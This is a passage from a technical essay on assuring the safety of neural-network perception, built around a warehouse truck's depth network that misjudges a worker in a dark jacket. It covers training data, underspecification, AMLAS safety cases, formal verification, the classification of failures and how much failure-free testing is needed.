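These give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, without varying the background or the distance. TR 5469 suggests borrowing combinatorial testing from conventional software. In this method, every pair of values, or every group of three, occurs in at least one test. Covering all pairs needs at least 16 images and covering all groups of three needs at least 64, which is far more practical than testing every combination. However, this leaves most combinations untested, and some of those may be dangerous.

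*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) gives examples of how much conditions affect perception. In one scenario, the car needed 25.55 metres to stop, but the perception system's confidence was negligible at that distance. It reached about 0.68 only at 16.55 metres, then dropped again. In another, heavy rain combined with a partly hidden object severely degraded perception. Testing each condition separately would not show how the system performs under both.

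Trained models also seem unpredictable, even though a replayed frame produces the same error every time. Nobody could have predicted that the network would go wrong on the frame with the dark jacket and not on the one before. TR 5469 notes that tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image can completely alter a model's output, and that ordinary sensor noise may sometimes have a similar effect. Small changes between frames can matter too. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, recalls the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an experimental Uber car killed a woman walking her bicycle across the road. The car's sensors had detected her, but the system kept changing its classification of her in the last five seconds before the crash.

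The last problem on the list is drift. In data drift, the inputs move away from those used in training. The warehouse may install new lamps, switch to a different type of camera, or give its staff dark winter jackets. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats such change as normal over the life of a deployed system. The network's parameters have not changed since its approval, but the approval tests no longer represent the conditions around it.

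In concept drift, the right answer changes but the images do not. Suppose the warehouse raises the truck's speed from 2 to 3 metres per second. With the same brakes and the same 200-millisecond delay, the stopping distance grows from 2.4 to 5.1 metres. Because the truck's network only measures distance and ordinary code decides whether to stop, an engineer can correct this by changing one number in the distance check. If the developers had instead trained a network to turn images directly into "stop" or "go", thousands of labels would be wrong, and they would have to relabel the data and retrain the network.

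Retraining can correct drift, but the team then has to revalidate the whole system, as after any other change to the model.

### Finding the fault behind one missed person

An engineer looking for the fault behind the error with the dark jacket would have several candidates:

| Possible fault | Evidence for it | What removing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| No similar images in the training data | A search of the data finds none | Collect and label images, retrain, repeat all tests |
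| Wrong labels | A second measurement contradicts them | Correct the labels and the process that produced them, then retrain |
| Unsuitable loss function | Similar images exist, but errors on them hardly raise the loss | Give dangerous errors more weight, retrain, and accept more needless stops |
| Network too small | Errors remain on the training images themselves, and a larger network removes them | Train a larger network and repeat the timing and hardware calculations |
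| Condition outside the operating domain | The documents exclude the condition | Prevent the condition, or extend the domain with new data and tests |

The engineer can start by running the network on its training images. If its outputs are correct for similar workers there but wrong in the warehouse, the training data probably lack variety. If its outputs for such workers are also wrong on the training images, more images of the same kind may not help, and the engineer should check the labels, the loss function and the size of the network.

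The loss is the easiest of these to change. In the earlier example, ten images with errors of two metres added only 0.2 centimetres to the average. If the team multiplies every dangerous error of this kind by 50, the same ten images add 10 centimetres, twice the network's typical error. Training then puts much more weight on correcting them. The network may reduce these errors partly by underestimating distances in doubtful cases, which would make the truck stop unnecessarily more often.

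*Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this idea beyond individual distances. It trains the perception model with formal safety rules for the whole system, so that training accounts for what the vehicle does as a result of an output. This addresses the right problem, since a two-metre error matters only if it changes the truck's behaviour near a person. However, people still have to write the rules and choose the training situations.

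In the last row of the table, the network may have no fault. Suppose the operating domain requires normal lighting, and a power cut leaves the aisle with only emergency lamps. The network was not meant to work in that light. The fault lies in whatever allowed the truck to keep driving, or in a hazard analysis that omitted power cuts. Narrowing the operating domain protects people only if something keeps the truck inside it.

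Sometimes none of these explanations fits. TR 5469 cautions that even a well-designed data set does not guarantee that training will produce the intended behaviour for each risk. The error then comes from a functional insufficiency, a shortfall in performance although nothing has broken, and the engineer can trace it only to the parameters as a whole.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Fixing the data set, loss function and network design does not determine which model training will produce. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. Similarly, a system with more unknowns than equations can have many solutions. For example, (5, 5) and (9, 1) both solve x + y = 10, and the equation provides no basis for choosing between them.

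For example, suppose every worker in the training images stands upright and wears a yellow vest. One network may locate people by the vest, and another by the outline of the body. Both do equally well on held-out images, because these show vests too. The difference appears only when a visitor without a vest walks in. The random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the images, may determine which of the two networks the team gets.

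D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. On the normal test images from ImageNet, a large public collection, the networks performed almost identically, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The standard deviation was only 0.3 points when the brightness was changed, so the seed matters much more for some conditions than for others. A network's score on the normal test did not help predict how well it would handle the altered images.

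Despite the stable average, the networks often disagreed on individual images. On average, a pair of the 50 networks gave different answers for 16% of the normal images and 51% of the images in ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. A larger model first trained on about 300 million images did better, but its copies still disagreed on 6% of the normal images and 25% of those in ObjectNet.

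The same team trained ten models to detect eye disease from photographs of the retina, again varying only the random starting values in the last stage of training. The models' results varied more on a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two models had almost the same calibration (how well a model's predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies) on four familiar cameras, but clearly different calibration on the new one. Replacing the cameras on a warehouse truck could reveal similar differences between models.

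Later work mostly supports these findings. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) forced several models to rely on different features of the same data. They conclude that developers cannot use scores on familiar data to identify the model that will do best on unfamiliar data unless they make further assumptions. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) adds that a different random sample of data also yields a different model. Two teams that photograph the same warehouse with equal care could therefore, in effect, specify two different networks.

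*Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) reports results for five copies of a street-scene detector, trained with different seeds. They scored 51.46 on average on a standard measure, with a spread of only 0.82, which the paper describes as reasonably robust. Combining the five raised the score to 54.29. Combining identical models would have changed nothing, so the five must have made partly different errors despite their similar scores.

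Such differences also make improvements harder to judge. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), which deals with medical images, calculates that variation between seeds increases the evidence needed to show that one model is better than another. If a retrained network misjudges slightly fewer crouching workers, the improvement may be due to the new images or to a lucky seed.

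Developers can use underspecification to find missing requirements. They can train ten networks with different seeds and compare them on crouching workers, dark jackets and people without vests. If the networks agree on the first two and differ widely on the third, the training data do not determine that behaviour, and the team knows which images to collect. Agreement is weaker evidence that the behaviour is correct, because all ten networks can make the same mistake.

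### Specifying the data and the labels

If data take the place of a specification, developers can at least specify the data. TR 5469 suggests stating how many images the dataset needs, which object classes, weather conditions, places and backgrounds it must contain, and how developers will split it between training and testing. A labelling policy states how people label the images, including how they handle partly hidden objects.

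A labelling policy forces the team to settle questions that the word "person" leaves open, such as whether to count a worker inside the cab of a forklift, a pair of legs behind a pallet, or a reflection in a polished floor. Once the answers are written down, reviewers can criticise them and two labellers will mark the same image the same way. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which describes an experimental emergency brake for cars, has precise rules of this kind. Each box around a pedestrian must contain the whole person and be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that does.

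These rules make the training set checkable, but they do not show that it contains the right situations or that the network has learned the rules the labellers followed.

### Deriving the data from the hazards

Developers can start from the hazard analysis when choosing the situations. TR 5469 proposes four checks: whether every safety-relevant scenario has data, whether the test data cover the reasonable variations of each scenario, whether each variation has enough images with enough diversity, and whether the results stay stable under changes that a person would regard as unimportant. For the scenario "worker crouching in an aisle", the variations include lighting and clothing, and developers might test stability by checking whether the measured distance jumps when the worker moves a hand.

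The most developed method of this kind is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York. Its first version, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, appeared in 2021. AMLAS has six stages, which cover scope, model requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence for part of a safety case.

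Paterson and colleagues demonstrate the method on their stop-sign detector. The hazard is that the car misses a sign and drives into a junction. From this they derive a requirement to detect any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. They also limit false detections to under 1% per frame and position errors to 1.2 metres. They translate these requirements into one for the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which is a common score that combines missed objects, false detections and the accuracy of the boxes.

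Data requirements follow from the requirements for the model. For example, the images must resemble those from the car's own camera, show British road signs, and represent every viable combination of the six features in the earlier table. In the worked example, the images turn out to come from Germany, so the team has to remove signs that do not exist in Britain. Too few images show heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones. The team would probably not have found either problem if it had only a general instruction to collect good data.

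A detector can meet a numerical target and still behave dangerously. Suppose a car passes 20 stop signs and sees each in 40 frames. A detector that misses either two frames of every sign or all 40 frames of one sign detects signs in 95% of the frames. In the first case the car can stop every time, but in the second it drives through a junction. The team therefore has to apply the 95% target to each sign separately. A single score such as mean average precision can hide this difference, so Paterson and colleagues require a justification that the chosen threshold satisfies all the original requirements.

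*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* applies the full AMLAS process to its emergency brake and addresses the missing specification by writing requirements for the model. One requirement is that, in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the system misses a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one image. A table links 12 requirements for the model to 19 requirements for the data, which restores some of the traceability lost in training, at the level of the data set. A formal inspection also led the team to add two requirements it had overlooked, on the size and appearance of pedestrians.

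The developers had to accept a very narrow operating domain. The brake works only in a simulator, on a single-lane rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The pedestrian must be upright, which excludes anyone sitting or lying on the road. One requirement is to identify pedestrians regardless of their appearance, but the simulator offers only eight figures. The developers trained the model on three of them and kept three others, including a child and a construction worker, for the final verification. This is a sensible way to test whether the model can identify new figures, but eight figures poorly represent the range of people who might cross a road.

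Real roads and warehouses have no complete catalogue of the scenarios a model may meet. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) uses a hazard analysis to derive safety goals for the perception of self-driving cars. One goal is reliable detection in "diverse and previously unseen driving scenarios". The goal is reasonable, but nobody can turn it into a list of images to collect, because a scenario on the list would no longer be unseen.

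AMLAS has spread nonetheless. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) mentions safety cases for machine-learned components in several driving systems, and *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends the method to models that learn by trial and error. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) objects that AMLAS concentrates on development, does not fully deal with systems that adapt in use, and has few software tools. Paterson and colleagues themselves say basic questions remain open, such as how to define precise metrics for safety requirements and how to justify the demands on the data. A completed AMLAS safety case shows a team's reasoning, but an assessor still has to judge whether it is good enough.

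### Borrowing requirements from sensor standards

The truck's developers could also take requirements from standards for conventional safety sensors. TR 5469 points to IEC 61496 and IEC TS 62998-1, which define a function for detecting people and break it into traceable parts. For instance, a certain number of pixels or measurements must return a value within a stated tolerance. Such a requirement applies whatever technology produces the values, including a neural network.

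For the depth network, a team might place a dark cylinder about as wide as a leg two metres from the truck, and require the network to estimate distance to within ten centimetres for 90% of the pixels that show the cylinder. (These figures are invented.) The network then has a measurable requirement, so missing the cylinder is clearly a failure.

A test object works well for a laser scanner because the scanner responds to physical properties such as size and reflectivity. If it detects a dark cylinder, it will very likely detect a trouser leg of the same width and darkness. A network may use any pattern that was useful in training, such as the shadow under a shoe or the lines on the floor, so it might measure the cylinder accurately but not the leg, or the reverse. The borrowed requirement defines a correct measurement, but the team still needs images of real people to find out how well results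 on the test object predict results on people.

### Proving properties of a network

Formal verification offers a stronger result than testing because it covers every input in a defined set. A typical property is local robustness. For one image x, the developers want to prove that

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ 10 cm

for every image x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than a small amount ε. Here f is the distance that the network computes for one point in the image.

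One way to prove this is to calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. If one unit of the network computes max(0, 3a − 2b), where a is between 0.5 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.2, the smallest possible result is 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1 and the largest is 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6. This calculation covers infinitely many inputs. Repeating it for every unit in every layer gives a range for the final distance.

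The ranges soon become too wide. If a later unit computes a − a, the answer is always 0, but a calculation with ranges treats the two values as independent and gives a range from −0.1 to 0.1. After many layers, the calculated range may span several metres, which is too wide to be useful as proof. An exact method avoids this by treating the positive and negative cases of each unit's sum separately, but the number of cases can double with every unit. Mohseni and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in all cases. They add that small models with few sensor inputs avoid this difficulty. Paterson and colleagues reported in 2025 that the methods did not yet scale to many of the networks used in industry.

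A successful proof would also provide little assurance about the worker in the dark jacket, because it covers only images almost identical to one the team already has, and a different worker changes thousands of pixels by large amounts. Paterson and colleagues therefore suggest properties with a practical meaning, such as robustness to fog. The DeepCert tool applies a mathematical model of fog to each verification image and finds the density up to which the network's answer stays correct. This is more useful to a safety engineer, but it still covers only the scenes in the verification set. The most important property is that the network gives correct distances for all people. Nobody can state this property in a form that can be proved, because that would require a mathematical definition of the images that show a person.

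Some researchers avoid this by verifying the system around the network. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) examines TaxiNet, a network from an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. It replaces the network with a table of error probabilities measured on a data set, then calculates how likely the aircraft is to go wrong. The errors differed markedly in frequency and kind between bright and dark images. An analysis based on the average of both would have described neither condition well, and the researchers could not have discovered this mathematically without separate data for each.

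*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a formal contract that describes how a perception system's outputs relate to the true situation. If the contract holds, a theorem guarantees that the controller can recover from any unsafe scenario that noisy perception causes. In the experiments, the controller recovered in only 73% of cases. The researchers had used another neural network to learn the contract from data, so nothing guaranteed that the perception system would conform to it. They expect the same problem with any contract learned from data.

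## Whether a wrong output is a random failure, and the testing that would prove it rare

The worker in the dark jacket is 1.5 metres from the truck, but the network outputs 3.5 metres, so the truck keeps driving even though nothing in it has broken. Engineers disagree about whether such a mistake is a random or a systematic failure, and therefore about whether the developer must calculate a failure rate or follow prescribed methods. The car industry has added a category for such mistakes that IEC 61508 lacks.

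### The case for a systematic failure

The failure is systematic under the standard's definitions because no hardware has degraded, replaying the frame reproduces the error, and only a change such as retraining the network or brightening the aisle will eliminate it.

By 2023, AI developers had begun to borrow FMEA and fault trees (diagrams of how component failures combine into an accident) from hardware safety. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) objects that these techniques assume random failures in parts whose function and failure rates engineers already know. Software failures are systematic, so measuring them as if they were random is infeasible and does little to uncover the design problems behind them. For example, a site manager could know that the fleet misses one person in 100,000 without knowing that dark jackets cause the misses.

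This is a good objection to relying on failure rates, but not to the techniques as a whole. A process FMEA of training can reveal a clock error in the labels without using any failure rates. Khlaaf also relies on the non-deterministic behaviour of machine learning models, but a depth network with fixed parameters normally behaves deterministically.

### The case for a share of the random-failure budget

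Those who want a failure rate for AI systems point to the errors that remain after careful development. Once a programmer has corrected the mistyped limit, the distance check has no known way of missing a person, but a depth network will probably still misjudge the distance to some people however often the team retrains it. Braband and Schäbe therefore propose counting an AI system's errors as dangerous random failures and allotting them part of the failure rate that the SIL allows. This requires the system to be predictable statistically, though not in every case.

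Their example is a program that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by one measured number, which follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) in each group. SIL 1 allows a PFD of at most 0.1. They give 0.05 to the hardware and 0.05 to the program, and divide the program's share again:

0.05 = α + 2γ

Here α = 0.025 is the calculated probability of a dangerous misclassification. The program estimated the group's average and spread from a limited sample, and γ = 0.0125 is the probability allowed for each estimate to lie outside its confidence limit.

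The same calculation could set a safety margin for the truck. Suppose 100 measurements show that the network's distance errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. If these figures were exact, the network would overestimate a distance by more than 19.6 centimetres in 2.5% of cases, and the distance check could stop the truck 19.6 centimetres earlier to allow for this. With only 100 measurements, the confidence limits are 2.3 centimetres for the average and 11.9 for the standard deviation, so the margin has to increase to 2.3 + 1.96 × 11.9, or about 25.6 centimetres.

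All this assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution. Under that distribution, an error of two metres, which is 20 standard deviations from the average, is practically impossible, yet the network made that error with the worker in the dark jacket. Braband and Schäbe call their example academic because it assumes that the true distribution is known. They pose the same task with an unknown distribution as a research challenge.

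According to *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd*, the hardware measure reflects how long equipment is unavailable between faults, tests and repairs, while in the usual model for software the failure probability stays constant over the product's whole life. More frequent proof tests would therefore reduce the hardware's 0.05 share of the budget but leave the program's 0.05 unchanged.

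For the truck, the budget could start from the more lenient target of 4 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. The hardware with two relays uses 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, which leaves 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ for the network, or about one missed person in 5.6 million hours. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) allocates probabilities in a similar way in a fault tree for an emergency braking system. Following recommended practice, the tree leaves out logic errors in the conventional software. It does assign a probability to the learned component, in an entry labelled as insufficient performance and not as a random hardware failure.

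*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from companies such as Airbus, Renault and Thales, argues that machine learning has both random and systematic errors. Software standards consider only systematic errors, so the paper concludes that these standards, in their current form, don't apply to machine learning. The random errors it describes include variance, a model's sensitivity to small changes in the training data. Chance does affect training, as the 50 classifiers that differed only in their random seed showed. But the parameters are fixed once training ends, and every truck in the fleet has the same ones.

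The white paper's comparison between a model's uncertainty and the risk the system can tolerate is more useful. If the uncertainty is much higher, careful engineering of the model can't make the system safe, and something independent has to filter out the model's errors. If the two are similar, developers have to control the model's errors and ordinary engineering faults together. If the uncertainty is much lower, the existing standards are enough. A depth network that misses one person in 1,000 clearly needs the independent filter. To claim that the truck falls into either of the other two cases, a team would have to show an error rate of about 10⁻⁷ per hour.

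### The case for a third category

A car can have an accident even when every component works as designed. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, calls the shortfall behind such an accident a functional insufficiency. It can be a gap in the specification of what the vehicle should do, or an insufficient specification or performance of one of its electrical or electronic parts. The older car standard, ISO 26262, assumes that the intended function is safe and covers faults that make the vehicle deviate from it.

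A functional insufficiency becomes dangerous when it meets a triggering condition. ISO (2021), a draft of ISO 21448, gives the example of a system that can't handle uncommon road signs because of gaps in its specification. For the truck, the insufficiency is the network's poor performance on dark clothing, and the triggering condition is a worker in a dark jacket. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) calls the resulting missed object an output insufficiency and distinguishes it from systematic failures under ISO 26262. It also cites an analysis of Californian reports on self-driving cars, which linked most disengagements (moments when the automated system hands over or is switched off) to machine learning in perception, decision-making and control.

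ISO (2022) concedes that functional insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, but justifies the separate standard because they require different measures. That seems right, since coding rules don't help a system handle a dark jacket, while a systematic search for triggering conditions might reveal the problem before anyone gets hurt.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, applies both car standards to AI. Malfunctions come under an adapted ISO 26262 and functional insufficiencies under an extended ISO 21448. ISO (2024) lists three sources of risk in AI elements: output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, speaks of an "AI error" in each case and distinguishes the errors by their cause. Applied to the truck,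 the scheme looks like this:

| Cause of the wrong distance | Class | Typical remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A particle strike flips a bit in a weight | Random hardware failure | Error-correcting memory |
| A library on the truck's computer multiplies wrongly | Systematic fault in the platform | Correct the library |
| The training data contain no dark jackets | Functional insufficiency | Collect data and retrain, or require vests |

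UL, a testing and certification company, illustrates the causal model in ISO/PAS 8800 with the example of an animal missing from a car's training data. The root cause is the incomplete data set, which results from an insufficient specification. The animal's presence on the road is the triggering condition, and the model's failure to detect it may lead to a collision.

This classification describes the dark jacket better than IEC 61508 does, but ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 apply only to road vehicles, so the truck's assessor still has to choose between random and systematic. The classification doesn't provide a target error rate either. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already broken down the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the AI component, which hasn't been done for cars that drive themselves under limited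 conditions. ISO has scheduled both documents for revision, ISO 21448 in October 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026.

### One missed person

Suppose a truck drives towards the worker in the dark jacket and a colleague presses the emergency stop in time.

An engineer who regards the failure as systematic treats all twenty trucks as defective, then replays the frame, looks for the cause, changes the design and repeats the tests. It doesn't matter how many hours the trucks had driven without trouble, because the fault was there all along.

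With a failure budget, the engineer counts the event and compares the total with the allowance. At 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, the chance of any failure in the fleet's first 100,000 hours is only 1.8%, so a failure in that time would be alarming. Over ten million hours the budget allows 1.8 failures, so the trucks could go on driving unchanged after a single one.

Under ISO 21448, the engineer would look for the triggering condition and estimate how often it occurs. If dark jackets are common, the team might introduce reflective vests, lower the speed in dim aisles or add new training data. If the condition is extremely rare, the team may accept the remaining risk.

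The systematic view is right about the cause, and an engineer who only counts failures would leave a known hazard in place. But that view provides no way to decide when a network that will always make some errors is good enough to use. The team needs a failure rate to decide that, and the rate exists whether the failures are called random or systematic. For example, the mistyped limit causes failures at some rate in any particular warehouse.

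In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) apply this to software in general. A program that carries out a safety function has a reliability requirement derived from that function, but IEC 61508 never requires developers to demonstrate that the program meets it. Ladkin and Littlewood believe such demonstrations should be routine, but know of very few.

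### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose a program fails with probability p on each demand, and the demands are independent. The chance of n demands without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below a certain limit, the developer needs a clean run so long that it would have at most a 5% chance of occurring if p were at the limit:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

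For a limit of 10⁻³, this gives 2,995 demands, or about 3,000. For a function that runs continuously and fails at a rate λ, the chance of t hours without a failure is e^(−λt), and the same reasoning gives t ≈ 3/λ. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Ladkin and Littlewood tabulate the hours, to which the last column adds the time that a single truck would need if it ran day and night:

| Rate to be ruled out, per hour | Clean hours, 99% confidence | Clean hours, 95% confidence | One truck, 95% confidence |
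|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 460,000 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.6 million | 3 million | 340 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 46 million | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 460 million | 300 million | 34,000 years |

Testing with more trucks takes fewer years. The fleet of twenty runs 100,000 hours a year, so it could rule out a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper limit of SIL 2, in 30 years. Showing that the network meets its budget of 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour would take 167 years. If one failure occurs during that test, the factor of 3 rises to 4.7, and the fleet needs 26 million hours instead of 17 million.

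Functions that rarely act are much easier to test. Demonstrating a probability of failure on demand (PFD) below 10⁻² takes only 300 demands without a failure, which a team could stage in a few weeks.

IEC 61508 uses the same mathematics in Annex D of part 7, an informative annex. The annex applies to existing software that a developer wants to show is proven in use. Ladkin and Littlewood find it sparse and sometimes misleading. Assessors told Ladkin that quite a few developers just "put in the numbers" from their operating records and declare their software good for SIL 2, 3 or 4. According to IEC, the third edition of part 7 revises the annex with new wording, explanations and examples. Voting on that edition closed in November 2026.

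Published figures don't always agree. Braband and Schäbe ask for 3 million failure-free hours at SIL 1 and 300 million at SIL 4. The SIL 4 figure matches that band's upper limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, but the SIL 1 figure is ten times what the upper limit of 10⁻⁵ requires. Braband and Schäbe consider such records hard to accumulate and conclude that assessors have to analyse the model itself.

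Engineers have known about this obstacle for decades. Ladkin and Littlewood name two 1993 papers as canonical, one by Butler and Finelli and the other by Littlewood and Strigini. They cite both for the finding that statistical evaluation alone is rarely sufficient, and that there are significant obstacles to relying on testing alone for software at SIL 2 and above. The truck's protective stop is in that range.

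### Wrong frames and missed people

Developers usually measure a network's errors per frame. Suppose the depth network is wrong on 0.1% of frames. At ten frames a second, it processes 36,000 frames an hour and is wrong on 36 of them. If each error were a dangerous failure, the failure rate would be 200 million times the network's budget.

Most wrong frames are harmless, though. Often nobody is near the truck, or the network underestimates a distance and causes an unnecessary stop. Even with a person ahead, the truck has several chances to react. At 1 metre per second, with the same brakes and delay as before, it needs 0.7 metres to stop. After a person comes within the 2-metre limit, the truck can therefore travel another 1.3 metres before the stop must be triggered. That takes 1.3 seconds, or 13 frames. If one correct frame is enough to trigger the stop, the truck hits the person only if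 the network is wrong in all 13.

If errors in successive frames were independent, the probability of 13 in a row would be 0.001¹³, or 10⁻³⁹. But the 13 frames show the same person in the same jacket under the same lamp, so a network that gets one wrong will probably get the next one wrong too. If its errors always lasted for a whole encounter, the probability would be 10⁻³. A frame error rate of 0.1% is compatible with both values and everything in between.

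Hawkins avoids this problem by starting from the hazard. For a car that must recognise stop signs, the vehicle-level analysis sets a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. Dividing this by the number of signs the car will pass in that distance gives the acceptable probability of missing a given sign. The system architect then specifies how many frames must show a detection, based on the frame rate and how the car's decision software combines frames.

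The truck's developers could do the same. If six people an hour come close enough to require a stop, the network's budget limits the probability of missing each one to 3 × 10⁻⁸. A trial in which the truck stopped for 3,000 people without a miss would show only that this probability is below 10⁻³. At six encounters an hour, that could mean one missed person every 167 hours for each truck, or about one every eight hours across all twenty trucks.

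Counting frames instead of encounters makes a test look far more thorough than it is. Three million frames without an error would appear to rule out an error probability of 10⁻⁶. The truck records that many frames in 83 hours and encounters people about 500 times in that period. If those encounters all involve the same ten employees, the test is weak evidence about how the system performs with anyone else.

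### Conditions for using the formula

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that future inputs must have the same distribution as the recorded ones, not just a similar one. Their example is software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a certain combination of inputs. The supplier's records naturally leave out maintenance. If that combination occasionally occurs in the new application, the software will fail, even though the inputs otherwise match the records.

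A change of season could have the same effect for the truck. Suppose the network misses half of all workers in dark jackets, who make up one encounter in 10,000 in summer and one in 100 in winter. In summer, 3,000 encounters would have an 86% chance of including no misses. In winter, the same number would include about 15.

Taken literally, this condition rules out almost every claim from past use. Ladkin and Littlewood discuss a client with some 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system, far more than SIL 3 requires. One run of an operating system lasts from start-up to shut-down, and its input is everything that arrives in between, including when it arrives. Hardly any such sequence occurs twice, and Ladkin and Littlewood don't see how anyone could show that future sequences will match past ones. Leftover data in memory can also make one run depend on the previous one.

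This is less of a problem for a depth network that processes each image separately, because it keeps no internal state between images. A team can also relax the requirement for identical inputs by measuring the miss rate under each condition and weighting it by how often that condition will occur at the new site. This would have predicted the winter failures if the team had thought to include dark jackets as a condition.

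Unlisted dependencies are a danger in conventional software too. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who had deliberately avoided relying on satellite navigation and told the assessors so. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. A depth network could depend just as unexpectedly on the shine of a particular floor.

The formula also requires that every failure be detected. Plant staff usually notice when a shutdown system fails, but if the truck fails to detect someone who steps aside in time, the event may go unrecorded. If staff report only one such miss in ten, three million hours without a report rule out a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour but not 10⁻⁶.

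A laser scanner could check the network's distances automatically, but it also makes errors. If the scanner is wrong in one encounter in 1,000, three million encounters will produce about 3,000 disagreements, and someone has to review each one to find out whether the network or the scanner was right. Errors they share, such as those caused by a reflection that affects both camera and scanner, produce no disagreement.

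### What retraining does to the record

The calculation also assumes that the program stays the same. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 warns that continuously improving a model undermines its verification and validation, because the model's behaviour moves away from the behaviour the team tested.

Suppose the warehouse team retrains its network every three months. Each version then runs for at most 25,000 hours across the fleet. Even if a version misses no one in that time, the team can only conclude that its failure rate is below 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which isn't enough for SIL 1. A team that replaces the network with a better one every time it misses a person will therefore never have a long record for the version in use.

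An old record for conventional software can keep some of its value after a fault is corrected. Ladkin and Littlewood mention research that uses the fact that faults are corrected after each failure to derive an upper limit on the expected number of failures and accidents. This reasoning is much harder to apply to the truck, because retraining the network on dark jackets may make it worse at judging people on ladders.

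The team can, however, keep the recorded images and replay them through the new network. This works quite well for a network that only measures distances, since the right answers stay the same. It works less well for the truck as a whole, because a truck that had braked earlier would have recorded different images from then on. The team also can't test the network on recordings it was trained on. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* considers statistical methods largely applicable to any technology, but advises extra care with machine learning because of overfitting, in which a model fits its training data too closely and does worse on new data.

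### Giving credit for good development

The formula gives the same result for a carefully developed network as for a carelessly developed one. It also doesn't give the probability that the network meets its target, although Ladkin and Littlewood describe 95% confidence as a 19-in-20 chance that the requirement holds. Strictly, 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were at the limit, 95% of trials of this length would include at least one failure. To calculate the probability that the network meets its target, an engineer has to state a prior belief about the failure rate and update it with the trial results. This is Bayesian inference. In its conservative version, the engineer states only a small part of that belief and assumes the worst about the rest.

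Ladkin and Littlewood cite a version from 2013 that combines a record of use with evidence that a program has no faults at all. Let θ be the probability, before any testing, that the program is free of faults, and let x be the chance that a faulty one would pass n demands. After n clean demands, the probability that the next n will also be clean is

(θ + (1 − θ)x²) / (θ + (1 − θ)x)

Nobody knows x, so the engineer uses the value that gives the lowest result. For θ = 0.5, this is x = 0.41, and the result is 0.83. An engineer who thinks the program is equally likely to have faults or to have none can therefore, after 3,000 clean demands, be at least 83% sure that the next 3,000 will also be clean. If the engineer sees no chance that the program is fault-free (θ = 0), the expression reduces to x, which can be close to zero, so the engineer has no such guarantee.

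A depth network that makes errors on its own test images is plainly not free of faults. Its developers could instead claim to be 90% sure, before the trial, that it misses people at no more than a tenth of the budgeted rate B. The worst case consistent with this claim puts the 90% at exactly a tenth of B and the other 10% just above B. After t clean hours, the odds that the network meets its budget are

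(0.9 / 0.1) × e^(0.9·B·t)

With B = 1.8 × 10⁻⁷, reaching a probability of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, takes 4.6 million hours. That is 46 years for the fleet, instead of the 167 years given by the simple formula. If the developers were only 50% sure at the start, they would need 182 years.

The reduction in testing comes entirely from the initial belief, which has to be supported by evidence such as the data requirements, the analysis of the training process and the safety case. Reasonable assessors could disagree about whether such evidence supports 90% confidence in a rate as low as 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Missing one person would also invalidate the calculation, because the worst case would then put the entire 90% at a rate of zero, which the miss has disproved.

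### Simulating rare encounters

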